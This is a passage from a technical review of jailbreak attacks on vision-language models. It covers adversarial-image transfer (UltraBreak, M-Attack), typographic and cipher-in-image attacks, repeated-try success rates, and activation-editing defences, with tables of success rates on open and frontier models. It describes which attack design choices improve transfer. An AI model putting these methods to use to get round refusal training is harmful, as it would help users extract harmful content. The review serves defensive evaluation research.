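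UltraBreak also rewords the request to push the model towards agreement, and this wording can have an effect without any picture. Cui and colleagues measured the wording's effect separately, so we can estimate how much the picture adds. They used a classifier to check whether each answer carried out the harmful request, and vague answers did not count. The table gives success rates in per cent on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

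| Condition | Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| Rewording only | 10.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 2.1 |
| Picture without restrictions | 63.3 | 27.7 | 2.3 | 80.0 | 9.4 |
| Picture with the usual loss | 57.7 | 51.5 | 2.9 | 88.9 | 17.3 |
| Full UltraBreak | 72.7 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 92.9 | 30.0 |

One way to express transfer is as the share of the picture's effect on the surrogate that remains on the target:

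$$R = \frac{A_{\text{target}}(\text{text and picture}) - A_{\text{target}}(\text{text})}{A_{\text{surrogate}}(\text{text and picture}) - A_{\text{surrogate}}(\text{text})}$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate. For full UltraBreak, this share is 98 per cent on Qwen-VL-Chat, 57 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 45 per cent on GLM-4.1V. On LLaVA-1.6 it is 3 per cent, because the rewording alone already worked on nine requests out of ten. If the attacked model in Schaeffer and colleagues' extra-data test also started from about 15 per cent, their pictures kept roughly 34 to 62 per cent of their effect, and that was between near-copies. UltraBreak kept a similar share or more on separately trained models.

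Cui and colleagues did not test a blank picture with the same wording. The unrestricted picture is a partial substitute because it is also unusual but was made without the features meant to help transfer. It raised the rate on Qwen2.5-VL by only two points, so adding an odd picture does not explain the 35-point rise there. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the unrestricted picture accounts for 17 points of the 62-point rise.

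Results on a second set of requests, SafeBench, are harder to interpret because the models already answered many of them. GLM-4.1V complied with 46 per cent without an attack, 8 per cent with the rewording alone and 66 per cent with the full attack. The picture's effect is 58 points when measured against the rewording alone and 20 points when measured against no attack.

### Little or no gain on frontier models

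Cui and colleagues also tested UltraBreak on closed models, using a subset of requests that left out the most harmful ones.

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

With the attack, the three smaller models complied with an average of 32 per cent of the requests, a result the paper calls highly effective, but they complied with 20 per cent without it. Judging from the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 50 requests, so the attack would have added one harmful answer on GPT-5 and five on Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers with the attack than without it.

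Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the size of the surrogate. In their tests on the Qwen family, attacks generally transferred better when the surrogate was larger and the target was smaller. Those tests used surrogates of 2 and 7 billion parameters and targets of 3 to 32 billion, so they are weak evidence about far larger models. Differences in refusal training or filtering could also explain the poor transfer to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

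M-Attack-V2 made GPT-5 give false descriptions in at least 96 per cent of cases, while UltraBreak raised GPT-5's harmful answers by two points. The attacks differ in method, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to treat a high rate of false descriptions as evidence that a model is easy to jailbreak.

### What separates the failures from the success

The choice of test models explains little of the disagreement between Schaeffer et al. and Cui et al., because Cui et al. also found that older methods failed. On AdvBench, the image attack by Qi et al. had an average success rate of 5.6 per cent on the five open models other than the surrogate, compared with 6.0 per cent without an attack. UMK, a later method that prepares an image and a text together, succeeded on 70 per cent of requests on the surrogate but averaged 5.2 per cent on the other models.

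The difference in scoring doesn't explain it either. Cui and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. UltraBreak raised the average from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. These scores are low but well above the baseline, so the transferred attacks produced some harmful content, not just agreement to help.

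The most likely explanation is therefore the way the pictures were prepared. On Qwen2.5-VL, the restrictions and the new loss each had little effect alone, but together they raised the rate to 36 per cent. However, UltraBreak's tests did not include the Prismatic models, so it is unknown whether the attack would succeed on them.

The restrictions also made shapes resembling letters appear in a picture that otherwise looked like noise. Cui and colleagues suggest that models trained to read text all respond to such shapes. UltraBreak's picture is an obvious pattern, with pixel changes not limited to a small budget, and part of its success may come from the same abilities that readable-text attacks use. FigStep, a readable-text attack, averaged 67 per cent on the five other models on SafeBench, close to UltraBreak's 71 per cent.

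### Do shared encoders explain transfer?

If two models use the same encoder, a perturbed image produces the same altered vectors in both. This explains some of the cases where an attack that makes one model misdescribe an image also works on another, as in Mei and colleagues' tests with CLIP.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaks did not transfer between models with the same encoder, presumably because each projector and language model responds differently to the altered vectors. Their attacks optimised the final answer, so they could exploit details of the projector and language model.

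An attack aimed only at the encoder might depend less on such details. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one encoder to make images that stand in for a malicious instruction, and report in *Multi-Faceted Attack* that these images transferred to a wide range of unseen open and closed models. They attribute this to visual representations that many models share. However, the result doesn't distinguish models that use the same encoder from models whose encoders behave alike.

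### Do similar training data produce similar weaknesses?

Separately trained networks may learn similar representations because they learn from similar pictures. This idea predates multimodal chat models. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the boundaries between categories lined up well across image classifiers, and called this a partial explanation of transfer. Its adversarial images, some made using several classifiers together, also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data the attackers did not know.

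In newer work, Zhao, Li and colleagues prepared pictures on one encoder and measured how closely the pictures matched their targets on others. The encoders included OpenAI's CLIP, versions of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. Pictures made on a CLIP encoder reached similarities of 0.11 to 0.24 on the medium-sized DINOv2, while those made on the other DINOv2 encoders reached 0.32 and 0.45. An attack therefore seems to carry over better between encoders trained in similar ways.

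Sharing a patch size often helped more than sharing training data. Against OpenAI's CLIP with 32-pixel patches, pictures made on the LAION version with the same patch size reached 0.58, while pictures made on OpenAI's CLIP with 16-pixel patches, which was trained on the same data as the target, reached 0.37. The same was true of attacks on the LAION encoder with 32-pixel patches and, by a narrow margin, OpenAI's encoder with 16-pixel patches, but not of attacks on the LAION encoder with 16-pixel patches.

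Patch size also made a large difference on some closed models. The researchers prepared pictures on pairs of encoders and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96 | 16 | 91 |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91 | 5 | 81 |

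A tester with only the 14-pixel encoders would have judged Claude 3.7 almost immune. The DINOv2 results are hard to explain by shared captions alone, because DINOv2 never learned from captions, yet attacks made on it transferred to GPT-4o almost as well as those made on CLIP. The surrogate and the target probably share some ordinary visual features, which most encoders learn, and some details of how they divide and process the picture.

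### Overfitting to the surrogate

A perturbation can also overfit, relying on peculiarities of the surrogate's weights that no other model shares, so that the picture works well on the surrogate and badly elsewhere. Cui and colleagues saw this on SafeBench, where their unrestricted picture succeeded on 90 per cent of requests to the surrogate and an average of 52 per cent of requests to four other models. Adding the restrictions lowered the surrogate's rate to 82 per cent and raised the others' average to 72 per cent.

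In M-Attack, overfitting can happen within a single surrogate. Zhao, Li and colleagues compared gradients from two overlapping crops of the same picture and found them nearly unrelated, with a similarity below 0.1 even when the crops had most of their area in common. A small shift changes which pixels fall into each patch, and the slopes change with it. They describe the gradient from one crop as a part $\mu$ that all crops share plus a part peculiar to that crop. Averaging over $K$ crops keeps $\mu$ and limits the variance of the rest:

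$$\text{Var} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single crop and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the peculiar parts of different crops. With five crops and no correlation, the limit is a fifth of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 36 per cent. Removing this averaging from M-Attack-V2 lowered its success rate from 68 to 57 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and from 58 to 44 per cent on GPT-6 Luna. Those drops come from 100 pairs each, but they agree with the explanation, as does Mei and colleagues' finding that pictures made on hardened encoders transfer further.

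Attackers traditionally use more surrogate models to keep an attack from overfitting to any one of them. This helps when the attack aims to change how a model describes an image. When Zhao, Li and colleagues added DINOv2 and a small multimodal model to their CLIP encoders, success on the three GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 points. For jailbreaks, however, Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacking eight varied models together did not improve transfer. Optimizing the attack against all eight took about as many steps as against one.

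They suggest that attacks fail to transfer because a picture can vary in too many ways. A picture 512 pixels wide and high has 786,432 values, each with 256 settings, which allows about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ pictures. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a list of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ options. With so many pictures available, an attacker can find one that exploits a different quirk in each of the eight models, and it need not contain anything that would affect a ninth. UltraBreak's results support this explanation. It used one surrogate model, and its attacks transferred largely because it ruled out most of those pictures.

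## Testing images whose harmful meaning can be read or inferred

Perturbed images work as attacks because the encoder's vectors no longer match what a person sees. In other attacks, the encoder represents the image correctly, and the image conveys a harmful request through written words, a coded message or a scene that implies it. The language model then fails by answering a request that it would have refused as typed text.

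### From a mislabelled apple to a written request

The first typographic attacks misled the encoder. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Some parts of CLIP's encoder mainly carry information about written text, which can outweigh information about the object. CLIP cannot answer requests, so the only harm was a wrong label.

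Once chat models had vision encoders, attackers could put the request itself in an image as readable text. FigStep (Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts a harmful request in the picture and keeps the typed message neutral. MM-SafetyBench, also from 2023, is a set of 5,040 test cases whose pictures show the subject of a harmful question as words, as a generated scene or as both. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) cites early results in which FigStep succeeded in 82.5 per cent of cases across six open models, and pictures of the MM-SafetyBench kind raised the success rate from 5 to 77 per cent.

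Newer models resist these attacks better, but unevenly. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reran both attacks on six models with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent. The MM-SafetyBench columns are for pictures that contain both words and a scene.

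| Model | FigStep, one try | FigStep, best of five | MM-SafetyBench, one try | MM-SafetyBench, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 10.1 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 | 11.3 | 45.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0 | 49.1 | 29.1 | 44.6 |

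A model's result on one attack is a poor predictor of its result on the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 is weak against FigStep and fairly strong against MM-SafetyBench's pictures, while the reverse is true of Qwen3-VL-32B. All six models are older than the GPT-6 models that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested for false descriptions, so the table doesn't show how the newest systems would perform.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports better results on MM-SafetyBench's original questions. The share of safe answers was 94.8 per cent for GPT-5.2, 90.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, 89.9 for Qwen3-VL, 85.3 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 78.8 for Doubao 1.8. Qwen3-VL looks much safer here than in the table above. Part of the difference could come from the questions, which include milder subjects such as legal and financial advice, or from the judge, Qwen3Guard, a classifier made by Qwen3-VL's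 developer.

### The same request in type and in pixels

On average, harmful requests succeed more often against recent models when typed than when written in an image, although FigStep's early success suggested the reverse. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request and five kinds of accompanying picture. It tested each combination on 16 models twice, once with the instruction typed and once with it written in an image. As judged by GPT-5, typed instructions succeeded in 50.7 per cent of cases and those written in images in 40.6 per cent.

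Misreading explains only a little of that gap. When Wang and colleagues excluded cases where the model had misunderstood its input, the rates were 50.9 and 42.3 per cent. The effect also varied between models. Moving the instruction into an image changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco found a much larger difference on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 1,000 jailbreak prompts that other researchers had written or computed, and tried each as typed text and as black words on a white image in 12 font sizes.

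| Model | Typed text | Picture, most effective font size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 |

The choice of prompts probably widened the gap between typed text and pictures. An algorithm had computed part of the wording of 229 prompts to jailbreak text models, and such wording may depend on exact tokens that a picture does not reproduce. These prompts worked on GPT-4o 76 per cent of the time when typed and 5 per cent as pictures. But typed text also did better on GPT-4o and Claude for the other three kinds of prompt, so the computed wording cannot explain the whole gap. The absolute success rates are high partly because the judge counted any useful detail as a success, and because the researchers had switched off the provider's filters for the three closed models.

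### Reading the words and refusing the request

The Balakrishnan and colleagues study also asked why some pictures of text work better than others. The researchers used two embedding models that accept both text and images, and measured the distance between a prompt $p$ and the picture $I$ of the same prompt:

$$d(p, I) = \left\| \frac{E_{\text{img}}(I)}{\|E_{\text{img}}(I)\|} - \frac{E_{\text{txt}}(p)}{\|E_{\text{txt}}(p)\|} \right\|_2 = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(I), E_{\text{txt}}(p)\big)}$$

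A small distance means the embedding model represents the picture and the words similarly. With JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel text to 1.090 for 28-pixel text, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41.

Attacks succeeded more often when the distance was smaller. Across the two embedding models and four target models, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93. The relationship also held when the pictures were blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded. Heavy blur raised the JinaCLIP distance by 12 per cent and cut success on Claude from 18.0 to 0.7 per cent.

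These correlations come from 12 averages, one for each font size, rather than 1,000 separate requests, so they don't show that distance can predict which request will succeed. The two smallest sizes also account for most of the pattern. On Claude, success rose from 1.2 per cent at 6 pixels to 10.5 at 8 and 21.6 at 10, then stayed between 16 and 19 per cent at every larger size, although the distance kept falling. Without the two smallest sizes, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of about −0.6 on Qwen3-VL, −0.1 on Mistral, 0.2 on GPT-4o and 0.8 on Claude. The distance seems mostly to indicate whether the model can read the text at all.

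A follow-up experiment supports this interpretation. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, altered pictures of hard-to-read text to bring their embeddings closer to those of the words themselves. They chose 50 prompts that had worked on GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed as degraded pictures. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 unaltered pictures and refused 10. After the alteration, it failed to read only 10, but it refused 28 and complied with one. Making the text readable mostly let GPT-4o recognise the request and refuse it.

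Other models refused less consistently. On Claude, the same kind of change to heavily blurred text cut empty answers from 39 to 14 and raised successes from 0 to 14 of the 50. If an attack using small or blurred text fails, a tester should therefore repeat it with clear text before attributing the failure to the model's refusal training.

In a post on Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest using embedding distance as a lightweight way to flag risky images. A defender would need some text to compare the image with, such as a list of known attacks. A small distance alone doesn't show that an image is dangerous, because the embedding of a clear picture of a harmless invoice is also close to the embedding of the invoice's text.

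### Meanings the model has to work out

A filter that reads the words in a picture can catch FigStep. Azulay and colleagues tested four methods that never state the harmful request in plain words. The picture conveys the request through a code of symbols, an everyday object that replaces a harmful one, harmless words that replace harmful ones, or a visual riddle whose answer is the forbidden idea. Each method has a text-only control that hides the request in a similar way.

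Three language models judged every answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance, and the majority label counted. When no label had a majority, the lowest score counted. All three judges agreed on 84.3 per cent of 3,975 evaluations, and only 24 disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models tested.

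The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of five tries succeeded or, for riddles, at least one riddle combination worked. The two replacement methods share one text control.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, text | 5.7 | 15.1 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Cipher, visual | 8.2 | 14.5 | 97.5 | 40.9 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
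| Replacement, text | 16.9 | 19.0 | 58.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| Replaced object, visual | 11.5 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 4.1 | 41.1 | 35.6 |
| Replaced words, visual | 14.4 | 48.6 | 32.8 | 12.9 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| Riddle, text | 24.5 | – | 67.9 | 39.6 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| Riddle, visual | 13.2 | 6.3 | 52.2 | 13.8 | 38.4 | 29.6 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that the two forms of input differ because safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful intent in pictures. Their table supports this for particular models and methods but not as a general rule. The visual form worked better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and the text form in 12. Riddles worked better as text on all five models tested in both forms.

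The clearest evidence for a gap between pictures and text comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, where the cipher succeeded on 65 of 159 requests as a picture and 17 as text. Nearly half of the difference came from the 33 requests about cybercrime, of which 24 succeeded as pictures and 2 as text. On GPT-5.2, the cipher succeeded on 13 requests as a picture and 9 as text, a difference that could easily be chance, and 11 of the 13 were requests for misinformation.

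Claude refused 95 per cent of all attempts with the text cipher but only 46 per cent with the visual one. It misunderstood another 37 per cent of the visual attempts, so the gap would probably have been wider if it had decoded the symbols more reliably. Claude may have refused fewer visual attempts because its training included many text ciphers and few visual ones. If so, the weakness need not extend to pictures in general.

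Misunderstanding also complicates the riddle results. Claude misunderstood 37 per cent of attempts with text riddles and 68 per cent with visual ones. Its refusals fell from 38 per cent with text riddles to 26 per cent with visual ones, so the lower success of visual riddles does not mean that Claude recognised more of them as harmful. Among the attempts it understood, Claude complied fully with 35 per cent of text riddles and 17 per cent of visual ones. Qwen3-VL-235B complied fully with 55 per cent of the text riddles it understood and 56 per cent of the visual ones, so misunderstanding accounts for the whole gap between the two types of riddle for that model. A model that gets better at solving picture puzzles could become easier to attack with them.

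Inconsistent scoring may also weaken the comparison for replaced words. In the paper's main text, only full compliance counts as success, but in an appendix on this method, partial compliance counts too. About a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers in the text control were partly compliant, so a difference in scoring could account for much of the model's apparent gap.

Azulay and colleagues also looked for a cause inside two open models. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the activations linked to refusal were strongest for harmful typed requests, weaker for openly harmful pictures and close to the lowest level for pictures with a replaced object. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, words for the dangerous object stayed prominent in later layers even after the object was replaced. The model may therefore infer the harmful meaning without producing the activity that normally leads to a refusal. Azulay and colleagues call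 this analysis preliminary, and the result for the smaller model is an average over only 20 pictures. The written answer still contains the harm, so a separate output classifier can look for it there.

### What five tries add

On Claude Haiku 4.5, one try with the visual cipher succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time. If five tries were independent and every request had the same chance of success, the best-of-five rate would be

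$$1 - (1 - 0.151)^5 \approx 0.56$$

The measured rate was 40.9 per cent, so the attempts did not all have the same, independent chance of success. Success varied by subject, from 73 per cent for cybercrime to 25 per cent for harassment, and the same difficult requests probably failed repeatedly.

A tester can express this as the number of independent tries that would give the measured result:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\log(1 - A_5)}{\log(1 - A_1)}$$

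where $A_1$ and $A_5$ are the success rates for one try and the best of five. For the visual cipher on Claude this gives 3.2. For FigStep on the same model, whose rates were 33.0 and 45.9 per cent, it gives only 1.5, while the independence formula would have predicted 86 per cent.

The number of tries therefore affects how the attacks compare. FigStep led the visual cipher by 18 points after one try but by only 5 points after five. The visual cipher's encoding changed between tries, which may have made its tries less alike. The gap between the visual and text ciphers grew from 11 points to 30. Testers cannot safely estimate a persistent user's success rate from a single-try rate, so they have to run repeated tries.

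### When the picture changes or supplies the harm

A picture can also weaken refusal by making a request seem legitimate. Wang and colleagues tested the same requests with different images. The requests succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time without an image, 37.0 per cent with a blank image, 43.2 per cent with a picture of a dangerous scene, 45.2 per cent with an identity credential and 47.7 per cent with an authorisation document. Most of the document's effect therefore came from its content, and the two images that suggested permission weakened refusal more than the dangerous scene did.

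The small average effect of a blank image may hide larger effects on individual models. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports that a blank image shifted refusal in 17 of 22 open-model settings, upward in some and downward in others, and that refusals of harmless and harmful requests moved together. This suggests that the image changed how readily a model refuses any request, not how well it recognises harm. Wang and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their results cannot show whether the documents affected general readiness to refuse or recognition of harm.

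Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the images in four published attacks. On most models, the request rarely succeeded alone or with an unrelated picture, but it succeeded substantially more often with the attack images. This is compatible with the weak results for plain pictures of text, because published attacks do more than move text from the prompt into an image.

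In all these cases, someone could still put the harmful request into words. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, study requests that cannot be put into words because the harm depends on information in a picture, such as a technical drawing or floor plan. A case qualifies only if the typed question alone cannot produce the harmful answer, the question with the picture can, and a written description of up to 512 tokens cannot adequately replace the picture. A filter that extracts text or writes a short caption would miss the details on which the harm depends.

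Frontier models refused or failed most of these requests when asked directly. The success rate was 0.6 per cent on GPT-5, 8.4 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. FigStep raised the rate on Claude to 24.4 per cent but left GPT-5 at 0.6 per cent. An attacking model that Zhang and colleagues trained to plan whole conversations reached 13.8 per cent on GPT-5, 46.3 per cent on Claude and 43.8 per cent on Gemini. The harmful goals and source pictures were the same as in the direct requests, so much of that rise comes from the conversation, and a test that sends each picture only once would miss it.

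## Finding whether the encoder or the language model fails

A model may answer a harmful request that comes with a picture because the picture keeps it from recognising the harm, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. The first failure calls for better handling of pictures, and the second calls for more refusal training or a correction inside the language model.

Neither failure corresponds neatly to one component. The language model produces the refusal, but recognition can fail in the encoder, in the projector, or in the language model when it combines the image with the text.

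### Recognising harm without refusing

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that jailbreaks result from a failure of refusal. They mainly study requests whose typed text is openly harmful. Earlier studies often moved the harmful words from the text into the picture. This changes the text and the image together, so a tester can't tell which change caused the jailbreak. Abstract harms such as fraud are also hard to infer from a picture. The main test set, HADES, has 750 harmful typed requests, each paired with a generated scene, a picture of harmful keywords, or both.

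The researchers recorded LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations at the last token of 3,000 ordinary inputs and 7,290 harmful ones, and divided the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those it answered. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that separate groups of vectors with flat boundaries. In the middle and deep layers, the probes separated the three groups almost perfectly. The harmful inputs that the model answered therefore formed a group of their own, whereas their activations should have resembled those of ordinary inputs if the model had mistaken them for harmless requests.

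The probe's ability to separate harmful inputs from ordinary ones is limited evidence that the model recognized harm in the images. The ordinary inputs came from LLaVA's training data and the harmful ones from two safety test sets with generated scenes and pictures of words, so a probe could separate them by style. The typed text in the harmful inputs was also openly harmful, so the probe may have detected harm that the model read in that text. The separation between refused and answered requests is more reliable because both groups came from the same test sets.

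Wei and colleagues also found safety warnings in a substantial fraction of the jailbroken answers, and take them as a sign that the model had detected the harm. But the phrases they searched for include "it is essential to" and "always ensure that", which are common in any advice. Their example of a jailbroken answer ends with a real warning that hacking is illegal, but it also uses "it is essential to" in an instruction to hide the evidence.

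### A direction from refusal to compliance

To measure what the picture contributes, Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction at each layer $l$ of the language model:

$$d_l = \frac{\mu_l^{\text{jail}} - \mu_l^{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_l^{\text{jail}} - \mu_l^{\text{ref}}\|}$$

Here $\mu_l^{\text{jail}}$ is the average last-token activation for harmful requests that the model answered, and $\mu_l^{\text{ref}}$ is the average for those it refused. The jailbreak-related shift is the part of the picture's effect that lies along this direction:

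$$s_l = \big(h_l(x,p) - h_l(\varnothing,p)\big)\cdot d_l$$

where $h_l(x,p)$ is the activation with picture $x$ and text $p$, and $h_l(\varnothing,p)$ is the activation with the text alone. Dividing $s_l$ by the length of the whole change gives a cosine. It was usually above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for ordinary inputs.

The shift grew with the harmful content of the picture. As the researchers reduced the noise covering the generated scenes, both the shift and the success rate rose. Among the five scenes generated for each request, those that CLIP scored as closer to the text produced larger shifts and more jailbreaks.

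These results are correlations, and jailbreaks should score higher than refusals on a direction built from the difference between them. Editing the activations while leaving the request, picture and weights unchanged gives better evidence. On HADES requests with both a scene and keywords, removing half of the shift cut the jailbreak success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9 to 46.2 per cent, and removing all of it cut the rate to 12.4 per cent. Removing a component of equal size along a random direction left the rate at 84.2 per cent.

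The reverse edit also worked. When the researchers added a typical jailbreak shift to requests the model had refused, it answered 79.9 per cent of them, compared with 1.6 per cent when they added a random direction instead. The direction therefore affects whether this model refuses. The edits alone don't show that the model recognised the harm, because a direction that made requests look harmless could have the same effect.

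All of these vectors are in the language model. Wei and colleagues did not compare vectors inside the encoder or at its output, so their results can't show whether the encoder represented the pictures correctly.

Models can also recognise a harmful request but fail to refuse it when the input has no image. *HARC* (2026) reports that in the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a clear internal sign of danger at layer 20 but still received harmful answers.

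### Harm that appears only in the picture

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that recognition fails in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They paired safe and unsafe requests with related pictures, then made a text version of each input by replacing the picture with a caption. They trained linear probes on the last-token activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B.

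Probes trained and tested on the text versions were about 90 per cent accurate in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on the inputs with pictures reached only about 65 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. When applied to the picture inputs, the text probes labelled about 70 per cent of the unsafe requests as safe. This could mean only that pictures move activations to a region where a boundary learned on text no longer applies. The 65 per cent result is harder to dismiss, because those probes were trained on picture inputs.

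The two studies seem to disagree about the same model, possibly because they used different inputs. Wei and colleagues kept the harmful words in the text, where LLaVA could recognise them. Zou and colleagues used requests whose harm could depend on the picture, and LLaVA-1.5 is poor at inferring that kind of harm. A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

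Newer evidence suggests that models can often recognise harm they see. *V-DEAL* (2026) tested six models on 300 videos to see whether they could identify the harmful intent, and 1,619 of 1,800 answers at least partly matched the reference explanation. But a model that can name the intent when asked about it may not use that knowledge when a user asks something else. That would fit the preliminary evidence on replaced objects from Azulay and colleagues.

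### Removing the shift

Both groups turned their explanations into defences that edit the language model's activations. Wei and colleagues' defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts the jailbreak-related shift whenever its cosine exceeds 0.2:

$$\hat h_l = h_l(x,p) - s_l\,d_l$$

Substituting the definition of $s_l$ gives

$$\hat h_l\cdot d_l = h_l(\varnothing,p)\cdot d_l$$

so at that layer the edited activation has the same position between refusal and compliance as the text alone. The rest of the picture's effect remains.

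Like JRS-Rem, the ShiftDC defence by Zou and colleagues subtracts a projection. But its direction runs from harmful text to harmless text, and it compares the picture with a caption instead of with no picture. Comparing the two defences therefore gives a rough test of the two explanations. If openly harmful requests succeed because the picture makes them look harmless, ShiftDC should restore refusal about as well as JRS-Rem.

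Wei and colleagues ran both on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | No defence | ShiftDC | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated scenes | 77.3 | 67.2 | 12.2 |
| HADES, scenes and keywords | 84.9 | 72.9 | 12.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, scenes and keywords | 81.4 | 45.7 | 11.7 |
| RedTeam2K, generated scenes | 39.3 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| HADES, harm only in the picture | 67.0 | 60.4 | 35.3 |

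The large gap on HADES supports the explanation that refusal fails. The choice of examples doesn't explain the gap, since jailbreak directions computed from MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K still cut the attack success rate on HADES scenes with keywords to under 14 per cent. ShiftDC did much better on another model, ShareGPT4V-7B, where it cut the success rate on HADES scenes from 58.1 to 26.4 per cent, but JRS-Rem cut it to 2.8 per cent. ShiftDC also looks stronger in Zou and colleagues' own tests, where it cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA from 62.4 to 8.5 per cent. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, whereas Wei and colleagues used the majority vote of a phrase search and two classifiers.

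JRS-Rem reduces performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions about pictures, fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its scores on two larger tests did not change. On the science test, accuracy fell most for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 86.8 to 85.3 per cent. These tests consist of ordinary questions, so they don't show whether the defence makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

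The defence also has fewer successful attacks to prevent on newer models. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.4 per cent of the HADES requests with scenes and keywords before the defence, and 0.9 per cent after it. Wei and colleagues tested no model above 19 billion parameters. JRS-Rem has no effect on text-only jailbreaks, as the equation above implies, and only someone who can edit the model's activations can use it.

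Wei and colleagues also gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence. The attacker's best patch, which covered the top quarter of every picture, succeeded on 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for a patch made without that knowledge. A single patch had to work for all 100 requests, so an attacker who prepares a separate picture for each request might do better.

### What a blank image changes

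Adding a blank image to a harmful prompt can weaken refusal, even though the image contains nothing harmful for the encoder to hide. Wei and colleagues report that adding one to the harmful text in HADES raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13 per cent, which probably means percentage points, since they use "per cent" that way elsewhere. Zou and colleagues found that blank images also moved activations towards the side that their text probes classify as safe.

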